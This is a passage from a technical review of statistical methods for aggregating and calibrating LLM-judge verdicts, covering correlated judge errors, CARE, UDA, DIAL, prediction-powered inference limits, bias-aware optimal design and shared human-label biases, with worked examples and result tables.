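Both rules also used the true probabilities, which nobody could have estimated from these votes. Three annotators can produce eight vote patterns, whose frequencies give seven independent numbers, but the model with shared couplings has ten unknowns. By this count, the model needs at least four annotators if couplings are shared and five if they depend on the label. Schoneberg, Kreienbrock and Campe (2021), in *An Iterative, Frequentist Approach for Latent Class Analysis*, describe the same problem with medical tests, where the data may not determine a unique estimate once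 the model includes dependence.

### What the separation theorems prove

Balasubramanian and colleagues also prove that ignoring dependence can be costly however many judges vote. Their first theorem gives every pair of judges the same coupling. Recode each vote as X_j = +1 or −1, and let

P(X | y) ∝ exp( β_y · (Σ X_j)² / 2K ), with β_0 < 1 < β_1,

for K judges. The number β_y measures the pull toward agreement. Below 1, a large panel splits about evenly. Above 1, it settles on one side or the other at random, and at β_1 = 1.5 about 93% of the judges end up on the same side. If π is the share of items with label 1, then as K grows,

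error of the independent rule = min(π, 1 − π), and error of the best rule → 0.

Each judge votes 1 with probability one half whatever the truth is, so a rule that assumes independence gets no information from the votes and always picks the more common label. The best rule uses only whether the judges agree. This example is unrealistic for comparisons of two answers, because no real panel splits evenly whenever the second answer is better and agrees on one of the answers, no matter which, whenever the first is better.

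The second theorem makes every judge better than chance. It adds a fixed push toward 0 when the truth is 0, and a push of size c/K toward 1 when the truth is 1. Now

error of the independent rule → π(1 − p), and error of the best rule → 0, with p = σ(2c·m).

Here m is the absolute value of the average vote the panel settles on when the truth is 1 (0.86 at β_1 = 1.5), and p is the probability that the panel settles on the right side. The theorem also requires m > 1 − 2q, where q is the chance that a judge votes 1 when the truth is 0.

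With β_1 = 1.5, c = 1 and q = 0.2, each judge is right about 80% of the time under either label. When the truth is 0, 80% of the panel votes 0. When the truth is 1, 93% of the panel votes 1 on most items, but 93% votes 0 on the other 15%. If both labels are equally common, the independent rule is wrong on 7.6% of items. The best rule is almost never wrong, because under it a 93% vote for 0 means the answer is 1, while an 80% vote for 0 means the answer is 0. This works only if every item with a given label produces one of these exact shares. Some items are always harder than others, which would make the shares overlap.

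A third theorem more realistically assumes that a hidden cause shifts all the judges' votes on an item. The rule that treats judges as independent then does worse than the best rule if the two disagree on some share of items in the limit. But if the hidden cause only makes an item easier or harder, by the same amount under either label, and the labels are equally common, both rules reduce to majority vote. Their accuracy is then the same, and both are wrong on the items that mislead most judges.

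### Tests with six judges

The practical test used Claude Sonnet 4.5, Claude Haiku 4.5, gpt-oss-120b, Llama 4 Maverick, Llama 4 Scout and DeepSeek-R1. They judged whether about 3,000 passages answered a question, whether 4,000 online comments were toxic, and whether 1,100 news summaries were correct. The table shows accuracy averaged over 20 trials:

| Method | Relevance | Toxicity | Summarization |
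|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 80% | 69% | 60% |
| Weighted vote, independent errors | 82% | 72% | 61% |
| Shared couplings | 88% | 77% | 64% |
| Couplings that depend on the label | 90% | 79% | 68% |

The last model made 44% fewer errors than the independent weighted vote on relevance, 25% fewer on toxicity and 18% fewer on summarization. It has 43 unknowns for six judges, compared with 13 for the independent model, so it needs more data. These fits used 1,000 to 3,000 items.

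The results may overstate how well the method works. Balasubramanian and colleagues tuned the settings by hand "for best performance", and measuring performance normally requires true labels, which a user of an unsupervised method would not have. They also did not compare the method with the best single judge, which beat or matched every stable method in Kohli's experiment.

It is also hard to know which version to fit without labels. *Estimating sensitivity and specificity of diagnostic tests using latent class models* (Keddie, Baerenbold and colleagues, 2023) points out that medical researchers often can't tell whether their tests are dependent, or whether the dependence affects all patients or only those with (or without) the disease.

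### CARE: modelling the hidden causes

Couplings describe which judges vote together but not why. Balasubramanian and colleagues show that a weak hidden cause produces a coupling between two judges that is roughly the product of how strongly each responds to that cause. *CARE* (Zhao, Shin and colleagues, 2026) models the causes directly. In it, the judges' scores depend on the quality of an answer and on other shared influences, called confounders, such as the answer's length.

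This can achieve more than giving good judges extra weight. Suppose judge A's score is an answer's quality plus twice its length, and judge B's is quality plus length. Both are biased, but doubling B's score and subtracting A's leaves only quality. The right multipliers are hard to find without knowing the quality of any answer.

One version, CARE-SVD, starts from the inverse of the scores' covariance matrix. Its entries show which judges remain related once the other judges' scores are known. Zhao and colleagues split it into two parts:

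inverse covariance = S − L.

The matrix S has few nonzero entries, which represent direct links between particular judges. L is a sum of a few patterns that run across many judges, one for each hidden cause. By default, the method treats the strongest pattern as quality, because quality should affect the judges more than the other causes do. If that is doubtful, the analyst can instead use anchor labels to identify the quality pattern or choose the pattern spread most evenly across judges.

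The proof that this recovers the hidden causes needs a strong condition. When each judge's response to quality is multiplied by its response to length, the products must add up to zero, or close to it, across the judges. If every judge rewards both quality and length, all the products are positive and the condition fails, so the guarantee does not cover biases that the whole panel shares.

Picking the strongest pattern fails in the same situation. Suppose every judge's score is 0.6 times quality plus 0.8 times length, plus its own noise, and quality and length are unrelated and vary equally. The judges then share only one pattern, which CARE would label quality even though its correlation is 0.6 with quality and 0.8 with length.

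A second version, CARE-Tensor, suits yes-or-no verdicts and preferences. It sorts the judges into three groups that should be independent once quality and a confounder are known. It then analyses how all three groups' scores vary together, which can separate hidden causes that pairwise correlations leave mixed. The table shows accuracy with 11 to 20 small judges (0.6 to 14 billion parameters). "Best rival" is the most accurate of the seven methods that don't model confounders.

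| Dataset | Majority vote | Dawid-Skene | Best rival | CARE-SVD | CARE-Tensor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | 51.7% | 54.6% | 55.1% | 58.0% | 56.4% |
| CivilComments (toxicity) | 69.1% | 73.5% | 73.9% | 77.8% | 74.9% |
| PKU, better answer | 70.1% | 55.1% | 73.4% | 69.1% | 77.9% |
| PKU, safer answer | 69.8% | 54.8% | 73.5% | 69.0% | 73.1% |
| SHP | 62.6% | 61.2% | 64.4% | 54.3% | 69.5% |
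| Summaries | 60.0% | 70.5% | 71.8% | 69.5% | 81.4% |

CARE-Tensor does better than every competing method on five of the six datasets, while CARE-SVD, another version of CARE, does worse than majority vote on three. Dawid and Skene's method does 15 points worse than majority vote on both PKU datasets. This could happen if it fit some other shared pattern instead of the truth, as with the copied judges.

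CARE-SVD had the lowest error on all six datasets of numerical scores. The largest reduction in error was 26.8%, on UltraFeedback, compared with majority vote, which suits numerical scores poorly. Compared with a plain average, the reduction was 9%.

CARE's gains were smaller in an outside test. Ahn (2026), in *AGORA*, drew 100 random panels of five judges from a pool of ten and measured the rank correlation with human ratings. CARE scored 0.559 on news summaries, compared with 0.543 for a plain average, 0.709 compared with 0.703 on chat replies, and 0.437 compared with 0.434 on translations. With only 50 items, CARE did no better than the average. AGORA, which estimates each judge's sensitivity but treats errors as independent, slightly outperformed CARE on all three datasets. Five judges may be too few to reveal hidden causes.

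### UDA: pulling judges toward the consensus

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *UDA*, use agreement itself as the training target. Each judge compares answers from ten models and gives each model an Elo rating, which changes after every comparison:

new rating = old rating + K · (result − expected result).

Normally, K is constant and the result is 1 for a win and 0 for a loss. UDA trains a small neural network to adjust both for each comparison. Its inputs include how closely each answer resembles the one the judge would write, which may reveal that a judge favours its own style. The network is trained to match the average of all ten judges' ordinary ratings.

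On 100 new prompts with human labels, UDA reduced the spread of ratings between judges by 63% and raised the judges' average correlation with human ratings from 0.65 to 0.81. But the plain average of the ten judges' ratings, which needs no neural network, had a correlation of 0.89. UDA mainly helps someone who can run only one judge after training.

Agreement was also a poor guide to accuracy. When Zhang and colleagues removed the inputs about the judge's own answer, the judges agreed slightly more than under the full method, but their average correlation with human ratings fell to 0.51, below its starting value. Zhang and colleagues call this a "false consensus".

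They prove that moving judges' ratings toward their average can't increase the total size of the errors. Whether it reduces the total depends on the direction of the errors. If three judges misrate a model by −40, +10 and +30 points, moving each rating halfway to the average halves the total error from 80 to 40. If they misrate it by +10, +20 and +60, the errors become +20, +25 and +45. The judges now agree more, but the total error is still 90 and the average is still 30 points too high.

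### Why these gains are compatible with the nine-judge result

In the nine-judge experiment, Dawid and Skene's method did best on AlphaNLI, where it raised the panel's accuracy from 88.7% to 89.5%, closing 10.5% of the gap to a simulated independent panel. On MNLI, it lowered accuracy from 72.0% to 70.7%. Weighting the judges by their measured accuracy, which requires true labels, gave 72.2%. Kohli also tried weights based on the correlations between errors. These closed 20.6% of the gap on RewardBench but did worse than majority vote on AlphaNLI.

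Dawid and Skene's method and accuracy weighting both ignore shared errors, so their failure doesn't contradict the gains from methods that model those errors. The judges also had similar accuracies on MNLI, from 64% to 72%, which left little to gain by reweighting. Kohli argues that CARE faces the same limit but did not test it. The effective number of votes describes only an average of the votes, so it doesn't rule out better combinations. As the example with length shows, other combinations can do better when judges share a bias to different degrees.

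How much a better formula can recover therefore depends on what the judges share. CARE's small judges probably differ more in their biases than Kohli's larger ones do, which would give the method more information to use. If judges only find the same items hard, there may be nothing to recover. Kohli's MNLI results closely match a model in which the judges share only this difficulty. In a two-answer version of that model, with interchangeable judges and equally common labels, the majority's answer is the more probable one however the votes split, so no rule that uses only the votes can beat majority vote.

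MNLI has three labels, however, and the panel's errors are unevenly spread across them. On items that all nine judges got wrong, 51% of the errors were verdicts of "contradiction", although only 16.5% of all items are contradictions. A model with terms for each label might use this pattern, but Kohli did not test one that also had couplings.

### Errors that every judge makes

A rule that uses only the judges' votes cannot detect errors on which all the judges agree. When the judges unanimously choose a given label, their votes are the same whether that label is right or wrong, so the rule must treat all such items alike. It could overturn every unanimous "contradiction" verdict, for example, but that would help only if most of those verdicts were wrong, and checking this requires true labels.

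The same applies to a taste that all the judges share. If they all vote for whichever answer looks more thorough, apart from a few random slips, a vote-combining model will rate that answer as better. It will also estimate low error rates for the judges, because it counts only the slips as errors. Ahn warns that AGORA inherits any bias that all the judges share, and Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that UDA may reinforce a bias that most judges share.

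A few trusted labels can reveal errors that the votes hide because all the judges made them. The nine judges were wrong on 29 of the 319 MNLI items on which they were unanimous. Checking a random 50 of those 319 items would have about a 99% chance of finding at least one error.

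## A few human comparisons used to correct many machine verdicts

Trusted labels can expose mistakes that every machine judge makes, but even the largest public leaderboard has too few of these labels. Sargent, Sun and colleagues (2026) report in *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* that in October 2026 the votes on Arena's math leaderboard could only place the top model between 1st and 29th. Machine verdicts are cheap, so several methods collect many thousands and correct them with a few hundred human votes. How many human votes this saves depends mainly on what the method assumes about how judges differ from people.

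### Fitting human scores along the judges' directions

DIAL, the method of Cai and colleagues, first removes each judge's position effect, which leaves one list of corrected scores per judge. It then looks for the few patterns that make up these lists. Suppose two judges score four models:

| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge 1 | 1.75 | 0.25 | −0.75 | −1.25 |
| Judge 2 | 1.25 | 0.75 | −0.25 | −1.75 |
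| Direction of agreement | 1.5 | 0.5 | −0.5 | −1.5 |
| Direction of disagreement | 0.25 | −0.25 | −0.25 | 0.25 |

The direction of agreement is the average of the two judges' lists of scores. Adding the disagreement to this average gives judge 1's scores, and subtracting it gives judge 2's.

DIAL assumes that human scores are also a combination of these directions. In the simplest version, they are the direction of agreement times a single number c, and the human votes are needed only to determine c. If people prefer A to B 62% of the time, the gap between A and B is 0.5 on the human scale, so c is 0.5. The gap between A and D is then 1.5, so people should prefer A to D 82% of the time, even though nobody has compared them. The human votes therefore don't have to link all the models, whereas in an ordinary Bradley-Terry fit they would.

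The assumption saves votes but may be wrong. Cai and colleagues work out when it pays, using four quantities:

- N is the number of models or answers to score.
- d is the number of directions along which the method fits the human scores.
- n is the number of human comparisons.
- Δ is the error that would remain with unlimited human votes because the true human scores don't lie exactly along those directions. It is the average Kullback-Leibler divergence, per comparison, between people's true preference probabilities and the closest ones that the directions allow.

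Fitting N free scores to human votes alone gives an expected excess loss of about (N − 1)/2n in predicting a new vote. Fitting along d directions gives about Δ + d/2n. Leaning on the judges therefore wins when

n·Δ < (N − 1 − d)/2.

With 21 models, one direction and Δ = 0.01, the right side is 9.5, so the advantage ends at 950 human comparisons:

| Human comparisons | Excess loss, human votes alone | Excess loss, along the judges' direction |
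|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.100 | 0.015 |
| 300 | 0.033 | 0.012 |
| 950 | 0.0105 | 0.0105 |
| 3,000 | 0.003 | 0.010 |

A Δ of 0.01 corresponds to errors of about 7 percentage points in win probabilities near 50%. If Δ were 0.001, the advantage would last until 9,500 comparisons. The first row is only a rough guide, because the formula is a large-sample approximation and assumes the judges' directions are known exactly.

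Since Δ isn't known in advance, DIAL also has an adaptive version. It minimises the loss on human votes plus λ times the loss on machine verdicts, and picks the λ whose fit should best predict a held-out human vote. A smaller λ lets the human votes change the directions themselves, and setting λ = 0 removes the machine verdicts from the fit.

Simulations with ten items agree with the theory. When human scores matched the judges' consensus, the fixed directions cut excess loss by a factor of 8 to 14 with at most 200 human comparisons, and raised Kendall's τ from 0.75 to 0.98. When human scores also depended on what the judges disagreed about, the excess loss of a fit along the consensus alone levelled off near 0.04. By the formula, the advantage of that fit would end after about 100 comparisons.

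### Results on three benchmarks

Cai and colleagues tested DIAL with 21 judges on Chatbot Arena (20 models and 5,430 decisive human votes), MT-Bench (six models, 842 votes) and PandaLM (five models, 842 votes). They calibrated it on votes from one part of the data and measured agreement with human votes in the rest.

| Benchmark | Human votes used | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | under 800 | DIAL ranks the models well, while human votes alone fail to give finite scores in some trials |
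| Chatbot Arena | 800 to 3,200 | DIAL's τ is higher than that of human votes alone by at most about 0.07 |
| Chatbot Arena, few machine verdicts | 1,000 | Fixed directions do badly, and the adaptive version stays close to the better of the two extremes |
| MT-Bench, few machine verdicts | 80 | The same |
| PandaLM, few machine verdicts | 60 | The same |

The 0.07 is an upper limit inferred from a rival method, AtC, which ranks the models by human votes and then adjusts the judges' scores to fit that ranking. AtC's τ was 0.017 to 0.056 higher than the τ from human votes alone and within 0.013 of DIAL's. AtC was measurably better than DIAL only with 3,200 human votes. DIAL is therefore most useful with a few hundred votes or fewer, where a plain fit may not exist.

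The assumption that human scores follow the judges' overall consensus failed for non-English prompts, which appear in about a tenth of the Chatbot Arena records. With all the calibration votes on these prompts, a statistical test rejected the assumption in every trial. When Cai and colleagues recalculated the consensus from the judges' verdicts on non-English prompts only, the test never rejected the assumption, and the ranking improved. A developer who calibrates on pooled votes could easily miss such a problem, because most of the votes are on English prompts.

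### Why a weaker judge saves at most half of the labels

*Limits to Scalable Evaluation at the Frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2025) studies methods that make no assumption about how the judge errs. The standard method is prediction-powered inference. Suppose a judge gives a new model a win rate of 70% on 10,000 prompts. On 200 prompts that people also judged, the win rate is 72% according to the judge and 64% according to people. The judge overestimates the win rate by 8 points on those prompts, so the corrected estimate is 62%. This estimate is unbiased whatever the judge's errors are, as long as the 200 prompts are a random sample.

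The remaining uncertainty comes mostly from the 200 prompts. It is small if the judge's verdicts closely track the human ones, because the difference between them then varies little. With the best weighting and unlimited machine verdicts, each human label is worth

1 / (1 − ρ²)

labels, where ρ is the correlation between human and machine verdicts. Dorner and colleagues prove that no other unbiased method does better with the same kind of data.

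They then show that ρ² can't exceed one half when the judge agrees with the trusted labels no more often than the model succeeds at its task. Suppose the model answers 900 of 1,000 questions correctly and the judge is right about at most 900 of the 1,000 answers, so it makes at least 100 mistakes. If it catches all 100 bad answers, its mistakes are all false alarms, and at least half of the answers it marks as bad are good. Each bad answer it misses lowers both the number caught and the minimum number of false alarms by one, so its "bad" verdicts are still right at most half the time.

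In the best case here, ρ² is 0.44 and each human label is worth 1.8 human labels used without the machine verdicts. For a model with success rate b, each label is worth at most 2b, which is always below two.

A high agreement rate doesn't guarantee even this saving. In this example, a judge that rejects a random tenth of the answers agrees with the truth 82% of the time, and its verdicts give the correct average, but they don't reduce the number of human labels needed.

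The limit of two no longer applies when judging is much easier than doing the task. If the judge makes only a tenth as many mistakes as the model, each human label could be worth up to 20 labels used without the judge, according to Dorner and colleagues. In their tests on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions, the factor exceeded two only when leading models judged the much weaker Llama 2 7B. Using a judge's probabilities instead of its choices raised the factor, but it stayed below two for models as strong as the judge.

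In pairwise comparisons, the model's "success rate" is its win rate, which is often close to 50%. If a judge agrees with people on 70% of verdicts, its agreement rate is higher than that win rate, even if the judge is the weaker model. The theorem then doesn't apply, but the formula with ρ still does. For a model that wins half its comparisons and a judge whose mistakes favour neither side, 70% agreement makes each human label worth only 1.19 labels used without the judge. This factor reaches two when agreement is about 85%. When GPT-4 judged six models on MT-Bench, the factor was below two for all six, though only just for some.

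### From win rates to scores

The theorem concerns averages such as a win rate. For two models, the Bradley-Terry gap is the log-odds of the win rate, so the same saving applies to the gap when samples are reasonably large.

With more models, Sargent and colleagues' PP-Rank applies the correction inside the Bradley-Terry fit, which adjusts the scores until each model's recorded wins match its predicted wins. PP-Rank calculates this balance from machine verdicts on many prompts, then adds the difference between human and machine verdicts wherever it has both. Each pair of models has its own weight, which falls toward zero if the judge is uninformative about that pair. In large samples, the scores are never less precise than those from human votes alone. PP-Rank also divides each vote by the probability of choosing that pair, because leaderboards tend to collect more votes on close or popular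 pairs.

Dorner and colleagues' proof doesn't cover this joint fit. But the gain on each pair still depends on how closely human and machine verdicts agree across prompts, so there is little reason to expect much larger savings. Sargent and colleagues also prove that the leaderboard must keep collecting some human votes on randomly chosen pairs unless the judge is perfect.

DIAL can save far more than half because its estimates can be biased. If Δ is zero, its excess loss with 21 models and one direction is a twentieth of the excess loss from human votes alone, so each human vote counts for as much as 20 votes used alone. The extra saving comes from assuming that people's scores follow the judges' directions. If they don't, the error Δ remains however many machine verdicts the developer buys.

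In *Human-Anchored Inference for Ranking New Models with Large Language Model Judges*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) present a method that needs no human votes on a new model. It uses old comparisons to learn each judge's sensitivity and its bias toward features such as length. It then assumes that both are the same for the new model and converts the judges' verdicts into a score on the human scale. The method therefore also assumes that judges have no bias toward the new model beyond what the measured features capture. The old human votes limit the precision because they determine the scale, and more machine verdicts on the new model can't reduce that part of the uncertainty. On Chatbot Arena, the method placed new models more accurately than competing methods.

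### Choosing which comparisons to buy

A developer with a fixed budget can also choose which verdicts to request. Du, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Optimal Design for Active Preference Learning with Biased LLM Judges* that the comparisons that are most informative when the judge is unbiased may be useless with a biased one.

Suppose a developer wants to learn how much people value accuracy, θ, from a judge with an unwanted taste for length, a. The judge's log-odds are x·θ + w·a, where x and w are the differences in accuracy and length. The developer can buy verdicts on two types of pairs:

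- In the first, the more accurate answer is also longer, with x = 2 and w = 2.
- In the second, the answers are equally long, with x = 1 and w = 0.

Verdicts of the first type depend only on the sum θ + a, so a developer who buys only that type cannot separate θ from a, however many they buy. This is true even though the first type looks four times as informative near even odds, where information grows with x².

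Du and colleagues' method, nuisance-adjusted optimal design (NAOD), subtracts the information that the verdicts can't separate from the judge's bias. In matrix form, what remains is

A − C·D⁻¹·Cᵀ.

A is the apparent information about human preferences, D is the information about the judge's bias, and C measures how much the two overlap. In the example, collecting only the first type makes A equal to C·D⁻¹·Cᵀ, so no information about human preferences remains once the judge's bias is accounted for. NAOD also prioritises the errors that would most change a trained chatbot's behaviour.

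They tested it on 49,635 Chatbot Arena comparisons with 17 judges. The budgets ranged from 32 to 512 human labels and from 256 to 1,024 machine verdicts. Regret measures how far the behaviour implied by the learned preferences departs from the behaviour implied by a reference fitted to human votes. The table gives averages over all judges and budgets:

| How the comparisons were chosen | Regret (×10⁻³) | Human votes predicted correctly |
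|---|---|---|
| No new comparisons | 8.86 | 57.82% |
| Human labels only | 18.25 | 56.84% |
| Where the outcome is most uncertain | 13.42 | 57.10% |
| At random | 4.88 | 58.22% |
| Most information, ignoring bias | 2.81 | 58.21% |
| NAOD | 1.99 | 58.27% |

NAOD's regret was 29.1% lower than that of the matched design that ignores bias, and it was lower at all 15 budget combinations. The advantage narrowed as the number of machine verdicts grew. However, NAOD predicted human votes barely better than random selection did, so the drop in regret may matter little in practice.

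The budgets also leave out most of the human labels. Du and colleagues used 8,575 earlier comparisons with both human and machine verdicts to learn the judges' biases. A poor description of these biases can make NAOD worse than the design that ignores them. In a simulation with 960 new machine verdicts and 960 human labels, NAOD did worse than the simpler design when there was little historical data, about as well with 960 historical records, and better with 1,920. A developer starting with only a few hundred human labels may be better off with the simpler design.

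### Modelling human and machine raters together

*BayesJudge* treats both human votes and LLM judges as imperfect, whereas the methods so far treat human votes as the target and only the judges as biased. Each comparison has an unknown strength of preference and an unknown tendency toward a tie, which together determine the probabilities of "A", "tie" and "B". Each person has a three-by-three error table like those of Dawid and Skene. Each LLM judge has a position effect, which the method estimates from verdicts in both display orders. After every comparison, the method updates its estimates of the answer and of the raters.

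People must be free to declare ties, because forced choices can't show how many comparisons are ties. If people have to choose and pick A 60% of the time, there may be no ties, or half of the comparisons may be ties that also split 60/40.

In a simulation of 1,000 comparisons with two people and two judges, the method estimated a position effect of 0.01 for an unbiased judge and 1.40 for a biased one. The distance between the estimated and true entries fell from 0.332 to 0.065 in the expert's table and from 1.136 to 0.054 in the novice's.

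The test on real data used news summaries from SummEval, with labels from three experts and five crowdworkers and verdicts from GPT-4o mini. The researchers hid one person's labels at a time and predicted them from the other evidence:

| Evidence used | Experts' labels predicted | Crowdworkers' labels predicted |
|---|---|---|
| Other people's labels | 43.7% | 68.9% |
| GPT-4o mini's verdicts | 59.5% | 39.2% |
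| Both | 65.3% | 42.3% |

Adding the machine verdicts to the human labels helped a lot with experts and hurt badly with crowdworkers. The crowdworkers mostly agreed with each other, while the experts were closer to GPT-4o mini. A joint model can detect this split without knowing who is an expert, but the labels alone don't show which group judges summaries better. A developer who calibrated GPT-4o mini to the majority of these eight people would probably move it away from the experts.

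### When the human labels are biased

Calibration makes machine verdicts match human ones, so whatever is wrong with the human ones can end up in the result. Random slips that are equally common on every pair mostly just shrink the gaps between scores. Biases that people share do more harm. Suppose that both people and a judge add something to the log-odds of the longer answer, and that the developer has enough votes to correct the judge fully:

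| Judge's bonus for length | People's bonus for length | Bonus after calibration |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1.0 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| 0 | 0.6 | 0.6 |

Calibration removes only the part of the judge's bias that people don't share. In the third row, people and the judge agree perfectly, so a developer would see nothing to correct. In the last row, calibration makes an unbiased judge biased. The anchor-label gate has the same weakness.

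If people have a bias that none of the judges share, DIAL's fit leaves most of it out, because the bias lies mostly outside the judges' fixed directions. But the fit would also leave out a sound human preference that the judges lack, and the votes don't show which of the two has been left out.

Real judges fit more than one row of the table. In the markdown test described earlier, four of the five judges favoured formatted answers more than people did. This resembles the second row if part of people's preference for markdown is a bias. Calibrating those judges to people would remove the excess but leave the preference they share with people.

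In *Label Effects*, Sun, Wu and colleagues found the kind of bias shown in the third row. They showed people and LLM judges the same text, labelled as either human-written or AI-generated. Both trusted it more with the human label, and eye-tracking showed that people relied heavily on the label. If the label is irrelevant to whether the text is trustworthy, human votes can't correct this bias in the judges, because they contain the same error.

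Some leaderboards try to remove such effects from the human votes first. *DSArena* includes a term for its users' position preference, and *What Wins a Vote?* (2026) adds length and formatting to a Bradley-Terry model of votes from Compar:IA, a French chatbot arena. As with LLM judges, the length and formatting terms may remove real quality along with bias. DIAL has no such terms for human votes, so any position or length bias in those votes affects the scores it tries to recover.

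A developer who has access to experts can use the same method to correct many crowdworker labels with a few expert ones. Dorner and colleagues note that their limit also applies here. If the crowd's majority verdict is less accurate than the model under evaluation, crowd labels can reduce the number of expert labels needed by at most half. For some biases, changing the display is cheaper than any correction. For example, hiding who wrote a text removes the effect that Sun and colleagues found, in both people and machine judges.
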